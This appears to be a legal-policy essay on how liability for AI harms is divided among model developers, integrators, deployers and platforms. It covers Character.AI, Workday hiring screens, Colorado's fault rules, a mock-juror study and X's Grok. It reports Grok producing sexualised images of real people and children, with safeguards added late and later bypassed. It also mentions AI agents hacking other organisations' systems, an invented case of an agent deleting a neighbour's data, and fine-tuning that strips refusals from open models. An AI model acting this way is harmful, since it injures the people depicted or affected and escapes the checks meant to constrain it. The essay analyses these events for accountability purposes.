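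Garcia's lawyers had an obvious financial reason to pursue Google, but the complaint also offered another. It alleged that the 2024 deal returned the founders to Google and left behind "a shell of a company". If that is accurate, the people and much of the value moved to Google while the liabilities stayed with Character.AI. Holding only the firm whose name is on the app liable would reward such arrangements. Still, a supplier's wealth does not make it responsible, and a court that stretched the component rule because the integrator was bankrupt would in effect make Google insure a business it says it never controlled.

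### The worry that suppliers will leave

Suppliers can cite an older precedent in their defense. In the 1980s a small Texan company, Vitek, made jaw implants that each contained about five cents' worth of Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. The implants broke down inside patients and badly hurt many of them. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and the patients sued DuPont. DuPont won most of the cases because it had sold a sound general-purpose material to a firm that designed the implant itself, but it spent many millions of dollars defending itself. It then stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and other large suppliers withdrew or restricted their sales.

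Congress responded by passing the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998 to keep materials available for devices such as pacemakers and artificial heart valves. A supplier that earned almost nothing from this market had good reason to leave it to avoid lawsuits, even ones it was bound to win. The Act allows a supplier of raw materials or components for implants to have a claim against it dismissed early unless it also made or sold the implant, or supplied something that did not meet the agreed specifications.

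A foundation model developer can make a similar case, since the revenue from a single clinic assistant would not pay for an afternoon of a lawyer's time. If courts routinely let claims against suppliers proceed to the exchange of evidence, as in *Garcia*, some developers might forbid medical or companion products built on their models.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Selling model access to businesses is central to these developers' business, so they are unlikely to abandon it as DuPont abandoned implants, although they might leave particular sectors. DuPont also could not alter its Teflon once a surgeon had implanted it, whereas a developer that hosts its own model can still correct it. The argument for the shield is therefore strongest for a developer that has published its weights and has no further part in the product, and much weaker for one that keeps control of its model.

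The 1998 Act also contains a compromise that would suit AI rather well on paper. Suppliers can get out of a case early, but after a final judgment against the manufacturer, a court can bring a supplier back if its negligence or intentional wrongdoing caused the harm and the victim is unlikely to recover in full from the other defendants. In a case like Character.AI's, this might come too late, because the developer's bankruptcy could prevent the victim from ever obtaining that first judgment.

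### Proposals in Congress

Several bills and drafts before Congress would settle parts of this by statute. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the earliest, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would apply product liability to AI systems nationwide and divide that liability between developers and deployers. The bill defines developers broadly enough that both the foundation developer and the integrator in the clinic case would probably qualify. A deployer is roughly the firm that uses or operates the system, such as the clinic.

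The newer proposals followed incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley argued that the people who make a reckless product should answer for it. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability for developers. He also pointed out that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced their bill. The bill's terms in the table come from a Chinese-language news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

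| Proposal | Developers | Those who use the AI | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Liable for careless design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or an unreasonably dangerous defect | Liable if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
| Senate "duty of care" draft | Must design products to prevent "catastrophic risks"; the government could block some releases | No separate duty reported | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
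| AI Agent Accountability Act | Liable for hacking if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack | Liable if they knew the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage | Introduced in the Senate by 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Third parties could sue them more easily | No separate rule reported | Draft in the House in October 2026 |

*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes the duty of care, and *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, proposed by the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. None of the four proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The White House and many Republicans are wary of new rules that might slow American companies in competition with China. In September the administration instead got AI executives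 to sign a commitment to certain safety values. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding".

The Hawley-Murphy bill ties liability more closely to the capacity to prevent harm than the AI LEAD Act does. Liability under the bill depends on whether the developer could have installed reasonable safeguards and on what it knew or should have known, so a developer would gain much less by never testing. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not help a family like Garcia's. The AI LEAD Act would, because it covers ordinary injuries and includes a form of strict liability. It would also largely protect a clinic that used the assistant as intended, which seems right because the clinic cannot inspect the model.

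The duty-of-care draft could even leave such families worse off. It would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Garcia sued under Florida's law of negligence and defective products, which is not specific to AI, so the effect would depend on how broadly Congress worded the override. If it covered ordinary injury claims, a federal duty to prevent catastrophes would replace the only law under which she was able to sue.

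## Workday and Colorado: dividing fault between a software vendor and the employer

Garcia had to argue that Google helped build another company's product. Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday over its hiring tools, argues instead that employers handed Workday part of their own job, deciding whom to interview. Workday sells human-resources software by subscription, so it is the integrator here, and the employers that screen applicants with it are the deployers.

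Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarises his complaint, which describes more than 100 applications since 2017 to companies that used Workday's platform, all unsuccessful. He sent one at 12:55 a.m. and had a rejection by 1:50. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing there. He sued Workday in 2023 but did not sue the employers.

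His main claim is disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately excludes a protected group. He doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate, although a defendant can still try to justify the practice. Workday denies the claim and said in a statement that its technology "looks only at job qualifications" (quoted in Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

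### The vendor as the employer's agent

The federal laws against discrimination based on race, age and disability bind employers and employment agencies. Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it, and she ruled on the amended complaint in July 2024.

The judge rejected the theory that Workday is an employment agency, because screening people who have already applied is not "procuring" employees, as the statutes require. Courts take "procuring" to mean finding candidates for an employer. Mobley had found the vacancies himself, on sites such as LinkedIn, and Workday's software was involved only after he had decided to apply.

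But the same statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeals courts elsewhere had held that a third party can be liable as an agent if an employer delegates a traditional employer function to it. Rejecting applicants is such a function. Mobley alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than simply applying each employer's criteria. The rejection in the middle of the night made it plausible that no human had decided. Judge Lin therefore let the disparate-impact claims go ahead. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending it.

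At the hearing, the judge had asked Workday's lawyer to suppose that a vendor secretly built a tool that rejected everyone who had attended a historically Black college, and that the employers using it did not know. The lawyer agreed that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. If the vendor could not be held liable as an agent, it seemed that nobody could be held liable.

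Under a 1978 Supreme Court decision that the order relies on, employers cannot avoid their duties by passing a discriminatory programme to someone else, so an applicant may have a claim against both the employer and Workday. This is partly outcome-based accountability, since Workday never agreed to answer to applicants but took on a job that carries legal duties. Capacity matters too, because only a firm that takes part in the decision qualifies as an agent, and such a firm can usually change the outcome.

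The judge gave the example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and filter out everyone over forty. The company that made the spreadsheet is not the employer's agent, because the software plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Neither is the email provider that carries the rejections. The distinction depends on what the software does, so the same product can fall on either side. If an employer sets Workday's platform to reject anyone without a nursing licence, the platform only applies the employer's rule, as a spreadsheet would. But if it ranks the remaining nurses by its own method, it takes part in the hiring decision, as a recruiter would.

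General chatbots are harder to place. A recruiter who pastes forty CVs into one and asks for the best five has let software take part in the decision, yet the chatbot's supplier may never have offered it for hiring. It would be odd to call that supplier the employer's agent, since agency normally needs the consent of both sides. A foundation developer whose model sits inside a vendor's screening tool is further away still. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* identifies this as the weakness of agency law, which may not reach the company whose training choices shaped the system. (The article also describes *Mobley* as a case in which a court held a company liable as the principal. In fact the court has held nobody liable so far, and it treated Workday as the agent.)

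### A collective action without a verdict

On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin conditionally certified the age claim as a collective action, a suit that other people can join by opting in. It covers applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's system had declined to recommend since September 2020. According to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), from the legal database Midpage, she drew on cases in which a single uniform policy justified trying many people's claims together. This fits the theory of the case, because the claims would have little in common if every employer made its own decisions. Workday can ask the court to undo this provisional certification.

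Sellers reports from court filings that employers using Workday's tools rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. That figure shows how large the case could become, but it is not the number of victims, because one person can send a hundred applications and many rejections would have had nothing to do with an algorithm.

Workday has since lost most of the arguments that could have ended the case early. In March 2026, Judge Lin held that federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that question immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page.

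Judge Lin's order of 22 June 2026 may matter more for supply chains. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood of the law firm Duane Morris, describes the order. Workday argued that under California's employment law an agent can be liable only if its customer is. Judge Lin disagreed, because the state's supreme court had already held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity. In 2024 she had dismissed a claim that Workday aided and abetted its customers, since Mobley had not named an employer that discriminated or shown that Workday knew of it. He doesn't have to do either to hold Workday directly liable. In the 2026 order she also allowed a claim that the software penalises signs of illness, such as medical leave.

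No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The latest reported rulings, from summer 2026, concern which claims may proceed and what evidence each side must hand over.

### Colorado's rule of relative fault

Even if Mobley wins, federal law gives little guidance on how a vendor and an employer should divide the damages. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that an employer liable for discriminatory pay could not claim a contribution from the unions that had negotiated it. Courts might also deny contribution to an employer that pays damages for its vendor's bias, leaving it to rely on its contract with the vendor. Colorado has written a rule for this situation.

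In 2024 Colorado passed an act requiring developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care against discrimination, but it never took effect. The state postponed it to June 2026, and a federal lawsuit then challenged it on constitutional grounds. A court stayed enforcement only because a replacement was likely, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The governor signed that replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

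The law now mostly imposes a duty to inform. It covers technology that materially influences a "consequential decision" about work, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public services. Like Judge Lin, the legislature excluded spreadsheets, but only if they need human analysis and do not use machine learning.

| Firm | Duties from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Developer (usually the integrator; sometimes the foundation developer) | Tell deployers the intended uses, known harmful uses, known limitations and types of training data; explain how to monitor the tool and review its output; give notice of material updates; keep records for three years |
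| Deployer (here the employer) | Tell people that it uses the technology; within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain the tool's role and how to learn its name, version and developer; correct wrong data; offer human review where commercially reasonable; keep records for three years |

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030 a firm usually gets 60 days to put a violation right first. A rejected applicant cannot sue over a missing notice. She can sue for discrimination under Colorado's existing law, and section 6-1-1707 governs how the firms then share responsibility:

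- The court divides fault between developers and deployers according to their relative fault for the violation.
- A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised, configured or contracted for, and that the tool materially influenced the decision.
- The section creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows.
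- A contract clause that makes one firm cover the other's liability for its own discriminatory acts or omissions is void. The ban does not protect an employer that used the tool for something its developer never intended, if the developer had supplied the required information.

The last rule is unusual, and probably the most valuable of the four for an employer with little bargaining power. A vendor that accepts 40 per cent of the fault in court cannot use its standard terms to charge that share back to the employer, though both can still buy insurance.

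Under the second rule, a general chatbot does not count as decision-making technology if nobody marketed or configured it for hiring and its terms of use prohibit that use. The recruiter's employer then answers alone. Component makers are also exempt if a customer builds their component into a hiring tool without their actual knowledge. Both provisions are fair to a supplier that had no reason to expect the use, but they also give suppliers a reason not to ask, much as the AI Act's exemption for suppliers that forbid high-risk uses does. "Actual knowledge" is a generous standard for a foundation developer that could find out by asking its customer.

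The first rule has a gap because the statute never defines fault. A firm can be liable for disparate impact without intent or carelessness, so a court may have to apportion fault for a violation that doesn't require any. Suppose a vendor's tool marks down gaps in employment, which disadvantages people who have been ill, and an employer raises the cut-off score so that the penalty decides more cases. The vendor is mainly at fault if fault depends on control over the method, but the employer is if it depends on who made the final decision. A judge could reasonably start from what each firm could have tested or changed, which would make the rule a form of capacity-based accountability, but the statute does not require that approach.

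As with Character.AI, the split matters most when one firm cannot pay. Suppose an applicant loses $100,000 in wages, and the court assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the employer and 40 per cent to a vendor that has since gone bankrupt. She recovers $60,000 if each firm owes only its own share, but she would recover the full $100,000 from the employer under joint and several liability. Colorado has generally limited defendants in injury cases to their own shares since the 1980s. It is not yet clear whether its courts will do the same in discrimination cases against two firms.

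### Blaming the machine

A defendant might argue that the AI acted on its own, so that part of the fault falls on no firm. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used the AI from making this argument when they are sued over harm from it. Colorado's section 6-1-1707 contains a narrower rule that using automated technology in a consequential decision is no defence to liability under other law. Judge Lin took much the same position in 2024 without a special statute, by refusing to distinguish between delegating a decision to software and delegating it to a person.

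AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame another firm. The foreseeability argument can come close to the barred one, because when people call a system autonomous, they mean in large part that nobody could have predicted what it would do. The statute also doesn't specify which firm should bear the share of fault that would otherwise have gone to the machine.

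That share is the subject of an experiment by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*. They recruited 199 people in the United States through the research platform Prolific, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and trained them to recognise legal fault. Each person judged two of four invented cases:

- A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer's voice, and a stranger uses one to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
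- A man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet plan together with a friend's advice to fast.
- An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces passages for other users.
- An AI agent asked to speed up a restaurant's website deletes a neighbour's business data from the server they share.

The mock jurors first divided fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company behind it and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

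In the first round, 36 per cent of jurors assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. They did so in roughly a quarter of all their answers, and more often in the two cases where the company had helped to cause the harm. When the AI dropped out, its share did not simply pass to the company. Three jurors who began with identical percentages in the case of the leaked novel show the range:

| | Victim | AI company | User | AI system |
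|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second round, first juror | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second round, second juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second round, third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved the AI's whole share to the company, and the second spread it in proportion to the existing shares. The third moved it to the victim and the user, and also took ten points off the company. Nguyen and colleagues call shifts like the third juror's "blame leakage". Of the answers that had faulted the AI, blame leaked in 71 of 97 (73 per cent) when measured against the first juror's approach, and in 26 of 95 (27 per cent) when measured against the second's. The lower figure is the better guide to whether people favour the company, because spreading a missing party's share in proportion is common in American law, while the higher figure depends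 on assuming that a company should absorb all of its system's fault.

In the third round, the researchers explained how the law would turn percentages of fault into money, and an on-screen calculator showed the result of each choice. Some jurors learned of rules with a sharp threshold, for example that a victim who is 50 per cent at fault gets nothing, or that a company at 51 per cent may have to pay for everyone. These jurors moved a party across the threshold in only 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that had heard only about rules without thresholds. Together, the threshold rules raised the proportion of outcomes favourable to victims by an estimated 3.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), but no single rule had a statistically clear effect.

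A few of the crossings look deliberate. One juror raised a company's share from 10 to 51 per cent and justified this by assuming the company had told users their data would be safe, though the case description included no such assurance. Another lowered a victim's share from 50 to 49 per cent and repeated their earlier explanation almost word for word.

Nguyen and colleagues infer that lawmakers could introduce joint and several liability for careless AI companies and users without tempting jurors to invent fault. The evidence supports this only weakly. The data are compatible with an effect as large as 15 points for the 51 per cent rule. The researchers also did not tell jurors who could afford to pay. They had sound legal reasons for this, but a co-defendant who cannot pay is the most likely reason for a sympathetic juror to stretch the facts. Real jurors also deliberate together and hear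 lawyers argue.

Colorado's rule has no threshold, so what each party pays depends on its exact share of fault. Jurors answered yes or no to whether each party had caused the harm, intended it, had an obligation to prevent it and was able to prevent it. Where one party ranked above another on these answers, it received at least as much fault in 84 per cent of comparisons. But where two parties had identical answers, their shares came within ten points of each other only 37 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent if the shares had been shuffled at random. Some of that spread is legitimate, because one party may be able to prevent a harm far more easily than another, even if both can. Even so, the results suggest that people judge who is more at fault much more reliably than how much more. In the example of the bankrupt vendor, lowering the employer's share from 60 to 50 per cent would cost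 the applicant $10,000.

In every case in the experiment, one company both developed and deployed the AI, so the experiment did not test how to split fault between a vendor and an employer. Nguyen and colleagues expect the two firms to settle their shares of fault by contract, but Colorado has now made that much harder in discrimination cases.

### Proving who did what

Before anyone can divide fault, the applicant has to show that a particular practice caused a disparity. In dismissing Mobley's first complaint, the court found it unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" was discriminatory, as Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024) reports. Workday later argued that its tools varied from one employer to the next, so there was no single practice to challenge. Mobley inferred a common practice from a hundred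 rejections by unrelated companies in different industries that had only Workday in common. This was enough to begin the exchange of evidence, but to win at trial he will need figures for large numbers of applicants.

Neither Workday nor its customers have had to give him those figures yet. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). A party has to produce only what it controls, and Workday's standard contract gives customers ownership of their content, as CDF Labor Law (2026) explains. Some of the customers the plaintiffs subpoenaed told them to ask Workday instead. The judge encouraged everyone involved to negotiate a solution.

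She also held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and the purpose was legal advice. Workday did not waive the privilege by publicising that it runs such tests. The company did have to produce the workforce reports it files with the government, since it uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

These rulings apply ordinary rules of evidence, and there are good reasons for them. A company that had to give every bias test to its opponents might stop testing. But the rulings' combined effect is awkward, because a contract written for other purposes keeps the vendor's knowledge of how the tool works separate from the employers' knowledge of whom they turned away.

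From January, Colorado's new notices will let an applicant find out which tool an employer used, which version and who made it, and both firms will have to keep records. That should identify the defendants, but it will not show how other applicants fared, which is the core of a disparate-impact claim. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* would place the burden of proof on companies, but this would not help her if she had to show a disparity first.

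A more useful reform would require vendors and employers to calculate rejection rates by age, sex and race for each tool and file them with a regulator. Judge Beeler upheld the privilege partly because Workday had not submitted its test data to a regulator, so results that a firm had to file would be much harder to withhold. Averages alone would not be enough. Stanford University research cited by Sellers found that a hiring tool can pass a bias audit in aggregate while still systematically screening out Black applicants. The figures would have to be broken down by employer and type of job, so the vendor would need a contractual right to get the data back from its customers.

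## Grok on X: platform law when the platform's own model makes the content

In *Mobley*, Workday may have to answer to applicants because its software took part in rejecting them. Internet law starts from nearly the opposite position, that a platform usually does not answer for its users' posts, even those it could have removed. This assumes that someone other than the platform made the harmful content. That assumption failed on X, the social network that Elon Musk's company xAI had bought in March 2025. In late December, xAI's chatbot Grok turned photographs of real people into sexualised images at users' request and posted them in public replies.

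### The bargain with platforms

In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, wrote on its financial message board that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud. The firm sued Prodigy for libel. Three years earlier a federal court had dismissed a similar claim against Prodigy's competitor CompuServe, because CompuServe did not review what appeared on its forums and so resembled a library more than a newspaper. But Prodigy advertised itself as a family service, screened posts for offensive words and appointed board leaders who could delete messages. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court held that this control made Prodigy a publisher, answerable for its users' libels.

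Together the two rulings penalised services for moderating, and so gave them a reason to stop. Suppose that users of two services each post 1,000 libels a year. One service employs moderators, who catch 900 of them, and the other employs none. After the Prodigy ruling, the first service may have to pay damages for the 100 it missed, while the second pays nothing for its 1,000.

Congress removed the penalty in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Its central sentence, quoted in *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), bars courts from treating a service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Another provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. In 1997 a federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* that a service keeps its protection even after someone complains. The court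 reasoned that if complaints created liability, services would delete whatever anyone objected to and avoid examining the rest.

An American platform can therefore safely moderate or do nothing. Its ability to prevent harm does not make it liable for what others post, which is the opposite of capacity-based accountability. There are exceptions, including for federal crimes. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has also required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request.

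The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives platforms less protection. A host can be liable for illegal content that a user stores with it only if it knows about the content and does not act quickly to remove it. On its own, this rule would bring back part of Prodigy's problem, because a host could avoid learning about illegal content by not looking for it. So under the DSA, a host does not lose its protection merely because it searches for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith.

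That makes looking less risky but gives nobody a reason to do it, so the DSA adds duties for the largest platforms, those visited each month by at least about 10 per cent of the EU's population. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) explains that these platforms must "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks" arising from the design, functioning or use of their services and "related systems". They must then reduce those risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for a breach. These duties require the party able to prevent harm to act, whoever wrote the content, whereas the protection from liability covers only content that somebody else supplied.

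### What happened on X

xAI had given Grok's image and video tool a "spicy" mode for adult material in August 2025. In late December X made it very easy to alter photographs that other people had posted. A user could write a request under a woman's picture, and the Grok account would reply with a new version in which she wore a bikini or less. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, users also had Grok undress children and put them in sexualised positions, and some images showed children suffering physical harm.

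Estimates of the scale depend on what researchers counted. According to Computer Weekly, the non-profit AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent of the images, and 81 per cent of those people presented as women. "Minimal attire" includes ordinary swimwear, so the figure alone does not measure how many images were unlawful or non-consensual.

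Vergnolle, citing the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, writes that Grok made at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. The group estimated this from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made over eleven days. Each sampled image stood for 230, so the figure corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample that appeared to sexualise a child. Some of these might not meet the legal definition of abuse material, and chance alone could move the estimate by about a fifth either way. The low end of that range is still more than 1,600 images a day.

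| Party | What it could change |
|---|---|
| xAI | The model's training; which requests it refuses; checks on uploaded photographs; the separate Grok app and website |
| X | Whether the Grok account could reply with images in public; who could use it; how fast the network removed images; which users to ban |
| User | The photograph, the request, and whether to share the result |
| Person in the photograph | Little beyond reporting the image or deleting her own pictures |

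X's first response focused on users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X's warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Users did choose the victims, and many of those users deserve punishment. But changing the model to refuse all such requests would prevent far more harm than pursuing users one by one.

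xAI and X made such changes only in stages. Jaruszewski (2026), in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*, reported on 7 January that Grok was still producing sexualised images of women and minors. Two days later X restricted image requests to the Grok account to paying subscribers, but the standalone app remained open to others. By 15 January X had announced measures to stop the account from putting real people into revealing clothes. It also promised that Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where this was illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). Reuters reporters who tested Grok after these announcements still obtained sexualised versions of photographs of themselves and their colleagues, even when they told it that the person had not consented.

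The two companies made the January changes quickly, which is good evidence that they could have done much more before launch. Limiting the block to countries where the images were illegal also suggests that Grok's behaviour elsewhere was partly a business decision. Vergnolle cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If so, xAI may have had little capacity to spot the danger in December because it had chosen to keep the team small.

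Grok's supply chain is unusually simple because one corporate group trained the model, built the product and ran the network on which the images spread. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026; funded by Microsoft) argues, much as Cobbe and colleagues do, that no single firm in a chain has enough knowledge and control to carry the whole burden. But this group could see the requests, the results and the complaints, so the accountability horizon was hardly an obstacle.

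### What regulators could reach

The European Commission opened proceedings against X under the DSA on 26 January 2026 over whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its network. The DSA requires a very large platform to assess a new function before launch if the function is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. In early December, Vergnolle still treated the case as pending, with no finding or fine.

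Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok as a risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and the controls on it as "managed". She argues that X should have included Grok, either as part of its own service or as a "related system". The wording of the DSA supports her, at least for the Grok account that replies to posts on X. If the Commission accepted X's omission, a platform could avoid the duty to assess risks by leaving its riskiest product out of the report.

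The case may take a long time. In another case about risk duties, opened in April 2024, the Commission took 31 months to reach preliminary findings. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), dated 3 December, says that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. An earlier case against X, unrelated to these images, moved faster and ended in a €120 million fine in December 2025, about two years after it began. Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reports that the Commission has since accepted X's proposed remedies in that case.

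The DSA's risk duties apply to X because it is a very large platform, but they do not automatically apply to a chatbot with its own app. Peers notes that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026, which shows that a chatbot can qualify if it searches the web for enough people.

Britain has a similar gap. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly once aware of it. Three weeks later Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Act covers services that let users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that makes an image for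 one person without searching the internet mostly falls outside the first two groups.

| What happens to the image | Duties under the Online Safety Act |
|---|---|
| The Grok account posts it on X | X must manage the risk of illegal images and remove those it becomes aware of |
| A user makes it in a one-to-one chatbot and then posts it on X | X has the same duties once the image is on its network; the chatbot's provider has none over making it |
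| A user makes it in a one-to-one chatbot and keeps it | No duty over illegal images; if the chatbot can make pornography, its provider must keep children out with age checks |

The last two rows are hard to defend as policy. The chatbot's provider can refuse the request before an image exists, while X can only look for copies afterwards. Parliament wrote the Act around the spread of content between users, which made sense when only users produced it. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been a crime in the UK to create such an image of someone without consent or to ask for one, but that offence is aimed at individuals. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, can go further up the supply chain. On 3 February it opened its own investigation into how X and xAI developed Grok, as well as how they deployed it.

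Ofcom has not yet reached a provisional decision on X. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). It had found that some accounts could see pornography without an age check, but the fault was unrelated to Grok and X corrected it. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Meanwhile, it is tightening the general rules. In September it warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes (Ofcom, 2026).

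### A ban that depends on safeguards

Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers "nudify" apps, which exist for this purpose, but a provider of a general image tool can also break it by marketing the tool without "reasonable and adequate safeguards" against such use. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

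For general tools, this is close to pure capacity-based accountability. A provider does not break the ban merely because one determined user gets past a good filter, but it cannot excuse a missing filter by blaming the user. The test also avoids the problem with the AI Act's compute threshold for fine-tuners, because it depends on what the system lets people do, regardless of how much training went into it.

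It is hard to decide which measures count as reasonable. Charging for the feature, as X did on 9 January, probably does not, because a paying customer can make the same image. Refusing to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph is more likely to count, although it would also block some harmless requests from people editing pictures of themselves. A plaintiff in the United States, in a complaint that Vergnolle cites, has accused xAI of leaving out "industry-standard guardrails". Judging safeguards by what competitors do would give regulators a standard that is easy to apply, but the standard would fall if the whole industry became careless.

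Open models are an even harder case. A developer can train its model to refuse these requests and publish the weights, and a stranger can then remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning. The stranger should answer for the altered system if they offer it to others. Enforcers will have to decide whether the developer's safeguards were "adequate" when anyone could remove them so easily, and their decision could determine whether companies can publish powerful image models in Europe at all.

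Vergnolle wonders whether vigorously enforcing existing law would have been better than a new ban. For images on X, she has a strong case because the Commission already had the power to act. But the DSA's risk duties do not apply to small nudify apps or to chatbots that the Commission has not designated, and the ban covers both.

### Generated text in American courts

The investigations and the ban may stop future images, but they don't compensate people already depicted. A victim who sues in the United States will probably face a Section 230 defense, and the outcome should depend on who provided the content. The statute defines an "information content provider" as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content, so a service and its user can both be providers.

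The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). A flat-sharing website required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and matched them on the answers. A federal appeals court held that the site had helped develop this content and could be sued for housing discrimination over it. The site kept its protection for an open comments box, where users wrote whatever they liked. The test courts took from the case is whether the service contributed materially to what made the content unlawful.

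By that test Grok's images look unprotected, because xAI's model added the nudity to a lawful photograph after the user typed a sentence. xAI would have a weak argument if it replied that Grok is a neutral tool that does what people ask, like a photo editor, because the user of a photo editor does the drawing.

Written answers are a harder case, because a model may only be repeating what it found. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result for a man's name showed it right after the words "indecency with a child". The phrase came from a different lawsuit listed next to his, and Google's software had joined the two pieces of text with an ellipsis. An appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because it had only shortened and displayed someone else's text. A chatbot does considerably more than that if it writes a new sentence accusing the man of the crime.

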